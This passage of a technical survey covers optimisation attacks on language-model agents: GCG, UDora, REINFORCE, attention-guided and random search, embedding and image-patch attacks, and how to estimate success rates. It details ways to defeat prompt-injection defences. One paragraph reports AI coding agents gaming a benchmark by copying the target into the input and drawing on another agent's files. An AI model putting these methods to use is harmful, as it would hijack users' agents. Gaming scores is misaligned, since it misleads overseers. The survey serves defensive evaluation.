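On the 40 other queries, algorithms with lower loss had higher success rates. The algorithms ranked in the reverse order by loss on the development query, and the one with the lowest loss there had the worst success rate on the other 40. A near-zero loss on one query is therefore weak evidence about the others, even with a target this direct.

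An evaluator can find out which part of an attack failed by recording the loss and the result of the environment check for every finished injection. If the loss is low but the agent didn't take the unwanted action, the target was badly chosen. If the loss is still high, the search failed, and the result provides little evidence about whether the target was a good choice.

### Targets built from the agent's own reasoning

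Many agents write a plan or a chain of reasoning before they call a tool. A fixed target requires the model to begin with a sentence that it would normally write only after a paragraph of reasoning, if at all. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) avoids this problem by rebuilding the target from what the agent writes.

The method first runs the agent with the current injection and records its reasoning. It then looks for the places in that reasoning where the name of the attacker's tool would fit most naturally, and replaces the text there with the name. The optimiser changes the injection to make the name more likely at those places. The agent then runs again, and the process repeats with the new reasoning until the agent calls the tool.

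To find the places cheaply, Zhang and colleagues score every position *j* in the reasoning using probabilities from the run they already have:

$$r_j = \frac{m_j + \bar{q}_j}{|t| + 1}.$$

Here |*t*| is the number of tokens in the tool's name, and *m*_j is how many of them, counting from the start of the name, already match the text at that position. *q̄*_j is the average probability of the matching tokens and the token after them. If a name has four tokens, two of them match and the average probability is 0.6, the score is 2.6/5 = 0.52. The method can insert the name in one new place at a time or in up to four places at once.

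The UDora paper compares UDora with GCG on InjecAgent, WebShop and AgentHarm. In WebShop, the attacker puts the injection in a product title to make a shopping agent pick the wrong item. AgentHarm tests jailbreaking.

| Test | Model | GCG | UDora, better insertion mode | UDora, success in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| InjecAgent | Ministral 8B | 50% | 72% | 97% |
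| WebShop | Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 57% | 62% |
| WebShop | Ministral 8B | 52% | 82% | 92% |
| AgentHarm | Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 89% | 98% |
| AgentHarm | Ministral 8B | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts a case as broken if any of eight UDora settings succeeded, while GCG had only one setting, so part of that lead comes from extra attempts. Comparing GCG with a single UDora setting is fairer. On InjecAgent with Llama, inserting the name in one new place at a time succeeded in 88% to 92% of cases, compared with 77% for GCG. Inserting it everywhere at once succeeded in 75% to 81%, about the same as GCG.

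The WebShop result is more convincing because the agent has to click on the attacker's product. On InjecAgent, Zhang and colleagues tested only the first step and counted a success when the agent chose the attacker's tool. The objective also contains only the tool's name, so it doesn't push the agent towards the right recipient or amount.

GCG's 99% on AgentHarm with Ministral fits the explanation about reasoning. Ministral often wrote its tool call immediately, even when the prompt told it to reason first, so a fixed target matched what it was going to do anyway. An evaluator should therefore check how the agent starts its replies in a few ordinary runs before choosing an objective.

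### Scoring whole outputs

Geisler and colleagues drop the fixed target altogether. They let the model write complete answers, have a judge give each one a reward *R* between 0 and 1 for harmfulness, and search for the input with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x(s,\delta))}\,[R(y)].$$

If *R* is 1 when the agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise, and *y* is everything the model writes during a run, this expectation is exactly the success probability *p*(*s*, δ). The reward itself needn't be differentiable. For a fixed output *y*, only its probability depends on the injection, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

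$$\nabla \sum_y P_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y P_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y)].$$

This is REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992. Since −log *P*_θ(*y*) is the token-forcing loss with *y* as the target, the method in effect samples outputs and uses the harmful ones as targets. Geisler and colleagues also subtract the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward, so that the search moves away from outputs that are less harmful than average.

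The attack is hard to start against a well-defended model, because every sample may be harmless, and the rewards then don't show how to improve the attack. To address this, the samples also include the old fixed target, the model's most likely output and, once the model has produced one, a harmful output. On Llama 3 8B, adding the harmful output raised success from about 35% to 56%, and adding the most likely output raised it to 73%. Extra random samples alone didn't help.

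These are their results with GCG as the search method on 200 harmful requests:

| Model | Fixed target | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The 2% would have made this defence look almost complete. Geisler and colleagues reached 50% when they started from harmful answers they had extracted from the undefended model, but only on the requests where such an answer was available.

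The same judge supplied the reward during the search and graded the final answers, which weakens the comparison. The search could have exploited the judge's mistakes, an advantage that GCG with a fixed target didn't have. Geisler and colleagues checked random examples and found no systematic problem.

They tested only jailbreaks, without tools. For an agent, AgentDojo's state check could replace the fallible judge as the source of reward. But each sample would need a complete agent run, and the check gives no partial credit for attacks that nearly succeed. So it may still be practical to start with a fixed target and switch to whole-run rewards once some attacks work.

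### Directing the model's attention

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) keep a fixed target but argue that its probability is a poor guide for the search. They ran GCG on 50 examples, then repeated it with random token changes instead of gradient-guided ones. Averaged over several starting points, the two versions reached almost the same loss. So they looked for a signal inside the model that might guide the search better.

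Language models of this type process text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. When the model is about to write a token, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens before it, which determines how much each of them contributes to what that head passes on. Pandya and colleagues reasoned that a model that attended only to the attacker's instruction would follow it, since it would have no other instruction to follow. For one head *h*, their loss is

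$$A_h = 1 - \sum_{j \in J} a_h(j),$$

where *J* is the set of tokens in the attacker's instruction and *a*_h(*j*) is the weight that the head gives to token *j*. The loss is zero when all the head's attention is on the instruction. The full loss adds up the heads and the target tokens, with a weight for each head.

The weight given to each attention head matters because a model can have over a thousand heads, and most have little effect on the target. Pandya and colleagues estimate each head's influence from the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to that head's attention weights, and ignore the 75% of heads with the lowest estimates. This worked better than weighting all the heads equally or using only the first or last layer.

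The ASTRA attack reduces the attention loss for 350 steps, then starts from the best injection so far and reduces the ordinary token-forcing loss for 150 steps. It was tested on two models defended with SecAlign, the training method behind Meta SecAlign. SecAlign teaches a model to ignore instructions in a marked data section.

| Optimised tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
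|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA did better in every row with the same number of steps and candidates. But giving plain GCG 15 more tokens helped about as much as changing the loss, and on Llama it helped more. The extra tokens went before the attacker's instruction, while the original 20 came after it, so position may explain some of that gain. On StruQ, an older defence of the same kind, GCG alone broke 28 of 40 examples on Mistral and 23 on Llama. ASTRA then broke 10 of the remaining examples on Mistral and 8 on Llama.

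SecAlign's designers reported a success rate close to 0% for GCG. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found that GCG's results against both defences differed markedly from those in the original papers. The new loss therefore explains only part of the difference from the published figures.

Pandya and colleagues tested 40 examples, after dropping 10 that their hardware couldn't handle, and did not test an agent. An attack succeeded if the model's answer began with the word "Hacked", which was also the search's target. The results therefore show that the attention loss helps a search reach its target, but not whether it gets more agents to take an unwanted action. ASTRA took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of model runs, and its memory use grows with the square of the input length, which makes it hard to use on agents with long tool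 outputs.

*IterInject* provides some evidence that attention matters in agents. Chen and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3.5-27B during 90 AgentDojo attacks, of which 28 succeeded, 30 partly succeeded and 32 failed. Attention to the attacker's text was concentrated in layers 31 to 47 and was higher in those layers when attacks succeeded. It also rose as their black-box method rewrote an injection.

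To test whether this attention causes the agent to comply, they blocked it in the 28 successful attacks. Blocking it in layers 31 to 47 changed the agent's tool calls in 9 cases, compared with 4 for layers 3 to 27 and 3 for layers 51 to 63. This suggests the middle layers matter most, but a difference of five or six cases is weak evidence, and 19 of the 28 attacks still worked with the attention blocked there.

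Raising the attention in the failed attacks by adding 10 to a head's raw score for a token changed the agent's behaviour in only 15 of 32 cases, even though this multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by about 22,000. An objective built on attention alone would apparently leave out much of what decides whether an agent complies.

Chen and colleagues think the model has a threshold, because it was confident in both the successful and the failed attacks and uncertain in the partial ones. If so, an injection could get steadily closer to working while its success rate stayed at zero, which is a good reason to search with a continuous loss. But the share of failed attacks that changed rose from 16% to 22%, 25% and 47% as they increased the boost from 1 to 2, 5 and 10, so any threshold must vary a lot between cases. The layers probably vary between models too, so an evaluator would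 need to locate them again for each new model, for instance with the head weights that Pandya and colleagues compute.

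## Searching for the input that makes the loss smallest

After the evaluator chooses a loss, a search algorithm looks for the injection that makes it smallest. Each change to a text injection replaces a whole token. With 30 free positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 3 million possible single-token changes. Testing them all would take about 3 million runs of the model, and search algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid this.

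### How GCG chooses a token

GCG uses gradients to guess which changes are promising, then measures the loss for a few hundred of them. To get a gradient for something as abrupt as swapping a token, it relies on how models turn tokens into numbers. A model looks up each token's embedding, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, in a table. This is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the token in use. If *E*_vi is the entry for token *v* at position *i*, and *e*_v is that token's embedding, then the embedding at position *i* is

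$$h_i = \sum_{v} E_{vi}\, e_v.$$

The formula also works for entries between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can differentiate the loss with respect to each one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive the result with the chain rule:

$$g_{vi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial E_{vi}} = (\nabla_{h_i} L)^{\top} e_v.$$

Replacing the current token *u* with *v* changes the loss by roughly *g*_vi − *g*_ui. If the loss is 6.9, the current token has *g* = 0.2 and a candidate has *g* = −0.7, the predicted loss after the swap is 6.0. One gradient calculation gives such a prediction for each of the 3 million swaps.

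The predictions are often wrong, because they assume that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one embedding to the other. GCG therefore uses them only to make a shortlist. In the version that Zou and colleagues published, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the current injection.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest *g*.
3. Create 512 candidates, each of which changes one randomly chosen position to a random token from that position's shortlist.
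4. Run the model on every candidate to get its actual loss, and make the candidate with the lowest loss the new injection.

With 20 free tokens, the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, and each step measures the loss for a tenth of them. The best candidate replaces the current injection even if its loss is higher, so the loss can go up between steps. An evaluator should therefore save the injection with the lowest loss so far rather than use the last one.

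The main difference between GCG and an older method, AutoPrompt, is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of candidates, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact target string in 3% of cases, compared with 57% for GCG, apparently largely because GCG spreads its candidates over all positions.

Xu and colleagues point out that GCG's ranking can favour replacement tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, where its predictions are less reliable. The predicted fall in the loss is proportional to the distance between the two embeddings multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the move and the direction of steepest descent. A token at distance 10 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 3.0, while one at distance 2 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8, so GCG ranks the distant token higher. Their algorithm, TAO, makes its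 shortlist by cosine alone and then samples from it, favouring swaps with larger predicted falls.

*Claudini* tested this change separately from TAO's other features. The study gave 33 algorithms the same amount of compute and 15 free tokens to make a model output ten random tokens. Averaged over five models, the loss was 3.26 for TAO's ranking and 4.43 for GCG. But automated tuning of GCG's settings also lowered its loss to 3.26, while tuned TAO reached 3.46. Tuning GCG is therefore worth trying before replacing it.

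### Running GCG against an agent

Hofer and colleagues gave GCG 800 steps, with 256 candidates at each, so it could change each of its 30 free tokens about 27 times on average.

Checking that a candidate's tokens stay the same when converted to text and back catches cases such as "net" followed by "work". These become the text "network", which the agent's software may turn into a single token, and the model then receives an input whose loss the search never measured. It's safest to run this check on the agent's whole input, because tokens at either end of the injection can also merge with the text around them.

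The position of the free tokens matters too. Hofer and colleagues compared three layouts on Qwen3-4B, using only AgentDojo's Workspace domain:

| Position of the 30 free tokens | Successful trials | Pairs with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before the attacker's goal and 15 after | about 14% | about 35% |
| All before the goal | about 8% | about 20% |
| All after the goal | about 3% | about 10% |

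Jailbreaks with GCG usually put all the free tokens after the harmful request. An evaluator who copied that layout would have measured a success rate of 3% here instead of 14%. The ranking of layouts may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one small model in the domain where attacks did worst overall, but trying all three layouts on a few task pairs takes little compute.

The injections that GCG finds mostly look like random fragments of words and code. One that worked in the calendar example included a fragment resembling the name of a command for sending email. Hofer and colleagues think the search had found syntax that the model associates with using its tools.

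For a universal attack, GCG adds up the gradients and losses from all the training tasks and chooses swaps that lower the total loss. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one task and adding another whenever the injection worked on all the tasks so far. Hofer and colleagues used all 18 training pairs at every step of their universal runs, which is why each run took 21.9 hours.

The universal injections succeeded in 24.1% of trials on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than the 23.0% for injections tailored to one task pair. The tailored search apparently missed injections it could have found, as TAP did on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks helps the search escape local optima, which are injections that no single swap improves but that are far from the best.

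### Does the gradient help?

Hofer and colleagues also tested GCG without its gradient. They replaced the gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and kept everything else the same, including measuring every candidate's loss. On Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. It succeeded at least once on about 67% of task pairs, compared with about 50%.

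This experiment covered only the Slack and Workspace domains. If it used all 40 of the study's pairs in those domains, the second difference is about seven pairs, which is too small to show that random proposals are better. But the results give no sign that the gradient helped, and Pandya and colleagues had already found that the two versions reach almost the same loss. Hofer and colleagues suspect that the loss varies too irregularly from one injection to the next for local gradients to help much.

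Leaving out the gradient saves only roughly 1% of the compute in each GCG step. Computing the gradient takes about as much compute as three ordinary runs of the model, and the step also needs 256 runs to measure the candidates' losses. The practical advantage of random proposals is that an evaluator with grey-box access can use them, because they need only output probabilities.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, a complete attack based on random proposals. The simplest form of RAILS jailbroke Llama-2-7B in 42% (±4 points) of cases, compared with 45% (±5 points) for GCG with the same number of free tokens and loss measurements, so the two did about equally well.

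The full version of RAILS reached an 80% success rate, mainly because of how it chose which injections to try at the end. The candidates with the lowest loss are often near-copies of one another, so RAILS records every candidate it measures, then picks 50 with the lowest loss and 50 from random points in the search. It runs the model on all 100, and a classifier checks the complete answers. When Nurlanov and colleagues allowed only one final attempt, the success rate was still 78%.

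The same approach should help with agents, where a low loss often doesn't lead to the unwanted action. An evaluator could save injections from throughout a GCG run and test them all in AgentDojo, rather than only the one with the lowest loss. Because these tests are used to choose the injection, the final success rate should come from new runs of it.

By contrast, the random-target test in *Claudini* suggests that gradients help. RAILS ended with an average loss of 13.01, far worse than GCG's 4.43. These figures appear to be averages per target token, since the totals for ten random tokens would be much higher. If so, RAILS made almost no progress. Its loss on Llama-2-7B was 11.1, which is worse than the 10.4 that a model would get by giving all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability.

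The different targets probably explain much of the disagreement. Hofer and colleagues' target was a sentence agreeing to the attacker's goal, which was already written in the injection. Many different swaps may make such a sentence more likely. A target of ten random tokens has no connection to the input, so very few swaps help, and a random search will rarely find them. An exact tool call probably falls in between. An evaluator whose target is a compliance sentence could reasonably split the runs between gradient-guided and random proposals, but should be more reluctant to give up the gradient when the output has to match the target exactly.

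### Searching between tokens

Continuous relaxations treat the entries of the one-hot vectors as continuous during the search, whereas GCG does so only to compute the gradient. Each position holds a weighted mixture of tokens, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, and the optimiser adjusts all the weights at every step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest values that are non-negative and add up to 1. Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC) starts with mixtures of many tokens and gradually reduces the number of tokens in each.

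A mixture of two tokens can have a very low loss even if neither token works alone, so the search result may fail when it is converted back to real text. In tests by Zou and colleagues, two early relaxations, PEZ and GBDA, never made Vicuna or Llama-2 output an exact target string, even with 16 starting points per target.

PGD and ADC handle this much better. These are the average losses from *Claudini* with random targets and equal compute:

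| Model | GCG | PGD | ADC | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 12.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 11.11 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 17.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 13.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 10.52 |
| Average | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.47 | 13.01 |

GCG, PGD and ADC perform almost equally well on average but differ on individual models. ADC nearly solved the task on Gemma-2-2B and did worst of the three on Llama-2-7B. Running all three and keeping the best for each model would give an average of 3.55, but would take three times the compute. An evaluator who has only run GCG may therefore be using a poor algorithm for their model without any sign of it in the results.

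### Embeddings that no one could type

A search can also adjust the embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens. This makes the loss much easier to reduce, because each position then has thousands of numbers that can take any value. But the resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any text. An attacker can't deliver them by planting an email, because the agent's software splits the email into tokens and looks up each token's embedding in the table.

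Anyone running an open-weight model can feed it whatever embeddings they like, so the attack is realistic for jailbreaking a downloaded model. For indirect prompt injection, its embeddings lie outside Δ, the set of injections the attacker could write. The attack's success rate is therefore not a lower bound on the worst-case rate *W*(*s*), and evaluators shouldn't report it as one.

Embedding attacks can still help an evaluator find mistakes. Every piece of text is also a sequence of embeddings, so the loss for the best possible embeddings is at least as low as the loss for the best possible text. If a search over embeddings can't make the target likely, the code may have a bug or the model may hardly ever write that target. If the search succeeds where GCG fails, some embeddings make the target likely, but there may be no text that does.

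### Attacking through images

An attacker can use continuous optimisation on an image and still deliver the result. Each colour value in an image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the optimiser can change it slightly, and rounding moves it by at most half a level. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, an image covering one-seventh of the area has about 890,000 such values. These allow far more possible inputs than 30 tokens do, but the set is easier to search because the gradient shows how to change all the values at once and stays fairly accurate when each change is small. Zou and colleagues also attribute the difficulty of attacking text to how little of the input an attacker can vary.

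In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) used this method to attack agents that operate a Windows computer. The agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and text. A version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images then processes the marked screenshot and writes commands for the mouse and keyboard. The attacker controls one picture on the screen, either part of the desktop background or an image in a social media post. The altered pictures, called malicious image patches, look harmless to a person.

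Each step computes the gradient of the token-forcing loss and adjusts the pixels. It then undoes any change outside the patch, rounds the pixel values to whole numbers, and limits how far each one can differ from the original picture. The agent resizes screenshots before they reach the model, so Aichberger and colleagues use an approximation of the resizing that lets gradients through. The screen parser has no usable gradient, so they choose a patch that its boxes don't touch and regularly check that the altered pixels haven't caused it to draw new ones, which never happened in their experiments.

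Aichberger and colleagues targeted two complete malicious programs, 33 and 52 tokens long, which the agent's software would run as soon as the model wrote them. One filled the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website. The researchers chose complete programs because an agent steered only towards a harmful goal often failed to write a working program by itself. Hofer and colleagues, working with text, had found an exact tool call harder to obtain than a sentence of compliance. Aichberger and colleagues, working with images, continued the search until every token of the program had a probability above 99%, which makes the whole program at least 72% likely for 33 tokens and 59% for 52.

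With a single request and screenshot, the search took up to 600 steps for the desktop background and 3,000 for the social media post. Running 600 steps takes roughly as much compute as 1,800 ordinary runs of the model, compared with over 200,000 for one of Hofer and colleagues' GCG runs. The models and inputs differ, so this shows only the rough size of the gap.

Patches made for one screenshot didn't work on any other, so Aichberger and colleagues also optimised patches over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps. Each range below covers the two programs and, except in the last row, both places where the patch could appear:

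| Patch optimised on | Tested on | Success, greedy decoding | Success, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and screenshot | The same | 100% | 100% |
| One request and screenshot | New requests, same screenshot | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request and screenshot | Same request, new screenshots | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests and 12 screenshots | New requests and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
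| 12 requests and 12 screenshots | The same, with a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| 12 requests and 12 screenshots | New screenshots, after the agent had browsed to the post | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The drop in the last row matters most for a realistic evaluation. When the agent reached the post, its input also included a record of its earlier steps, which the patches had not been optimised for. An evaluator who shows the patch only at the first step will therefore tend to overestimate its success.

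The new screenshots were also fairly similar to the old ones. No desktop icon ever covered the patch, and the attacker's post was always the first in the feed. Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model wrote the exact program, without checking what happened to the computer afterwards. Writing the program is still much closer to the harm than promising to act, since the agent's software runs whatever program the model writes. The method also depends heavily on having the right weights. One patch, optimised for 74,000 steps, worked on all three models used in the search but largely failed on a fourth from the same series.

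### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini*, first released in March 2026 and later revised, used its random-target test both to compare existing search algorithms and to develop new ones. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model running as a coding agent, the code and results of the 33 existing algorithms. In each round, the agent wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of compute and used the resulting loss to plan the next one. It ran 100 of these experiments, first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B and finally Gemma-7B.

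For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the existing algorithms with Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, using 100 trials for each. They did all the tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B, so the AI agent had the advantage of developing its algorithms on more varied models. That advantage can't fully explain the agent's lower loss, because its sixth algorithm already beat the best of the 2,500 tuning trials before the agent had moved on from Qwen.

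The researchers then tested the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that had not been used to develop any of them. The attacker could freely choose 20 tokens in a section marked as untrusted and had to make the model answer "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. Claude's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 instructions, as did one by Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An algorithm by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 92%, and the best tuned baseline on 82%. On the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B, Kimi's algorithm succeeded in 92% of cases and Claude's in 84%.

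Claude's best algorithm combines two versions of ADC and rescales some of the gradients inside the model. The researchers found few new ideas in any of the algorithms, and most of those were ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. When Claude started with only GCG, its best loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. The AI agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, which human evaluators had evidently not done thoroughly enough.

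The new algorithm isn't the best choice for every model. On Llama-2-7B its loss was 4.49, worse than the 4.15 for plain GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG. The 100% result is also weak evidence about agents, because the model only had to write one fixed word, with no tools to call and no multi-step task to complete. Nasr and colleagues' attacks, which reached 96% on a Meta SecAlign model, had to make an agent carry out the attacker's goals in AgentDojo, so the two percentages measure different things. *Claudini* doesn't test whether its algorithms would do better than GCG at attacking agents in this way.

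The AI agents also sometimes found ways to lower the score without improving the attack. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 wrote an algorithm that started the search with the ten-token target already copied into the input, which had room for 15 tokens, so the model could simply repeat it. The researchers told GPT-5.5 to stop doing this and left the algorithm out of the main comparison. In another run, GPT-5.5 had only GCG to start from, but it found the files of a Claude agent working on the same computers and began to build on Claude's algorithms. The researchers stopped that run and resumed it from an earlier point.

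Testing on new random targets didn't expose the copying trick. Copying works for any target, so the algorithm had a loss of 0.04 on them, while Claude's best algorithm had 0.26. The trick showed up only when the researchers changed the task and the same algorithm did worse than the tuned baselines on Meta-SecAlign. Evaluators who let AI agents write their attacks should therefore choose between the algorithms by running them on real agent tasks and using the environment's own check to measure success.

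## Counting successes and estimating the rates

An evaluation produces a result for every trial, and the evaluator wants to summarise them in a single rate. For each model and attack, Hofer and colleagues had 1,920 results from 80 task pairs, 4 optimisation runs and 6 tests of each injection. The same results can give rates that differ by a factor of six, depending on the counting rule.

### Three rates from the same trials

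Let *n* be the number of task pairs and *m* the number of trials on each. Let *x*_ij be 1 if trial *j* on pair *i* carries out the attacker's goal, and 0 if it doesn't. In this notation, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_{ij}.$$

Success@N is the share of pairs that the attack breaks at least once:

$$\text{Success@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j x_{ij}.$$

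Here *N* is the number of optimisation runs, which was 4 in the study by Hofer and colleagues. Their definition doesn't make clear whether all six tests of each injection count, but their results for GPT-5 show that they do. The universal TAP attack had an ASR of 4.7% and a Success@4 of 30%, or 24 of the 80 pairs. If only one test per run counted, there would be 320 trials, and 4.7% of those is 15 successes, too few to break 24 pairs. Presumably a pair counts as broken if any of its 24 trials succeeds.

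ASR@k describes a persistent attacker who makes *k* attempts on the same target. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds on pair *i* with probability *p*_i, then

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

An evaluator can estimate this for any *k* up to *m* without running anything new. If *c*_i of the *m* trials on a pair succeeded, the chance that *k* trials drawn from them at random include a success is

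$$1 - \binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

If 4 of 24 trials succeed, six trials drawn at random from the 24 will include at least one success 71% of the time. Averaging this probability over the pairs gives a rate that can be compared with a result from a paper that allowed six attempts.

The relevant rate depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one injection to each of 1,000 users, with a mix of tasks like the test set's, can expect about 47 successes at an ASR of 4.7%, however unevenly those successes are distributed. Someone trying repeatedly to hijack one person's agent will care more about ASR@k.

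The *k* in ASR@*k* may also leave out most of the attacker's attempts. *SecPO* reports ASR@800 for an attack that writes up to 800 injections per case and learns from its failures. It reports ASR@10 for another attack, PISmith, but the 10 excludes the 15,000 attempts used to train PISmith's attacking model against the defended model (10 passes over 100 examples, with 15 attempts per example in each pass).

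None of these rates estimates *W*(*s*), the success probability of the best injection for a pair. ASR includes the weak injections, and Success@N counts an injection that worked once in six tests as a full success. To estimate *W*(*s*), an evaluator can pick the injection that succeeded most often for each pair and then test it again. The new tests are needed because picking the highest observed rate favours lucky results. If four injections each have a true success rate of 50% and get six tests, the highest of their four observed rates will average 71%.

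### Clustered successes

If universal TAP had a 4.7% chance of success per trial on every pair and all trials were independent, 24 trials on each pair would break about 68% of pairs (1 − 0.953²⁴), or about 55. The attack broke only 24 pairs, so its successes must have clustered on pairs that were much easier than the rest.

| TAP attack on GPT-5 | Successful trials | Pairs broken | Successful trials on the broken pairs |
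|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 4.7% | 30% | about 16% |
| Single-task | 4.5% | about 14% | about 32% |

The two attacks have similar ASRs, but the universal one broke about twice as many pairs, and the single-task one succeeded about twice as often on the pairs it broke.

Universal TAP never succeeded against GPT-5 in the Travel domain, which explains some of the clustering but not all of it. The ASR on the other 60 pairs is about 6.3%, and equal vulnerability would predict about 47 broken pairs, still twice the actual number. The difference also can't come from one of the four universal injections being better than the others on every pair alike, since that would push the expected share above 68%.

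*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a model of such clustering, developed for jailbreaks. Each case has its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The expected share of cases still unbroken after *N* attempts is then

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

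where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Setting α to 0.158 and β to 3.2 reproduces both of the GPT-5 figures, and the formula then gives rates for other numbers of attempts:

| Attempts per pair | Pairs broken if all are equally vulnerable | Pairs broken under the Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 24 | 68% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 60% |

The last two rows are only an illustration. Two parameters will fit two numbers whether or not the model is right, and the 24 trials weren't fully independent, since each injection accounts for six of them. Under the model, every pair also breaks eventually, but GPT-5 may resist these injections every time on some pairs. The table does show how misleading it can be to extrapolate from the per-trial rate as though all pairs were alike.

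Clustering can also change while the ASR stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success probabilities across prompts changed greatly. Two evaluations with the same ASR can therefore have different ASR@k because of a difference in temperature that neither report mentions.

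### Randomness and confidence intervals

An agent's runs can still differ at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on one benchmark. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass, and its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. These were ordinary coding tasks, but an agent under attack also works over several steps, and an early difference in wording can change the later steps.

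Repeating each trial reduces this noise but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 80 pairs. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval around 4.7% in 1,920 trials gives about 3.8% to 5.6%. The formula treats the trials as independent, but a trial is far more likely to succeed on a pair that has already broken than on a random pair.

The intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies to agent tests, measures this dependence. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeats of the same task. If it equals ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the usual formula assumes by a factor of

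$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

In the Beta model, ρ is 1/(α + β + 1), or about 0.23 for GPT-5. With 24 trials per pair, the factor is 6.3, so the 1,920 trials give about as much information as 306 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 2.3–7.1%.

An evaluator with the full records can use the bootstrap to get an interval over pairs without assuming a Beta distribution. The evaluator draws 80 pairs at random with replacement, keeps all 24 results for each pair drawn, and computes the ASR of the new set. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of these ASRs. Resampling single trials instead of pairs would again make the interval too narrow.

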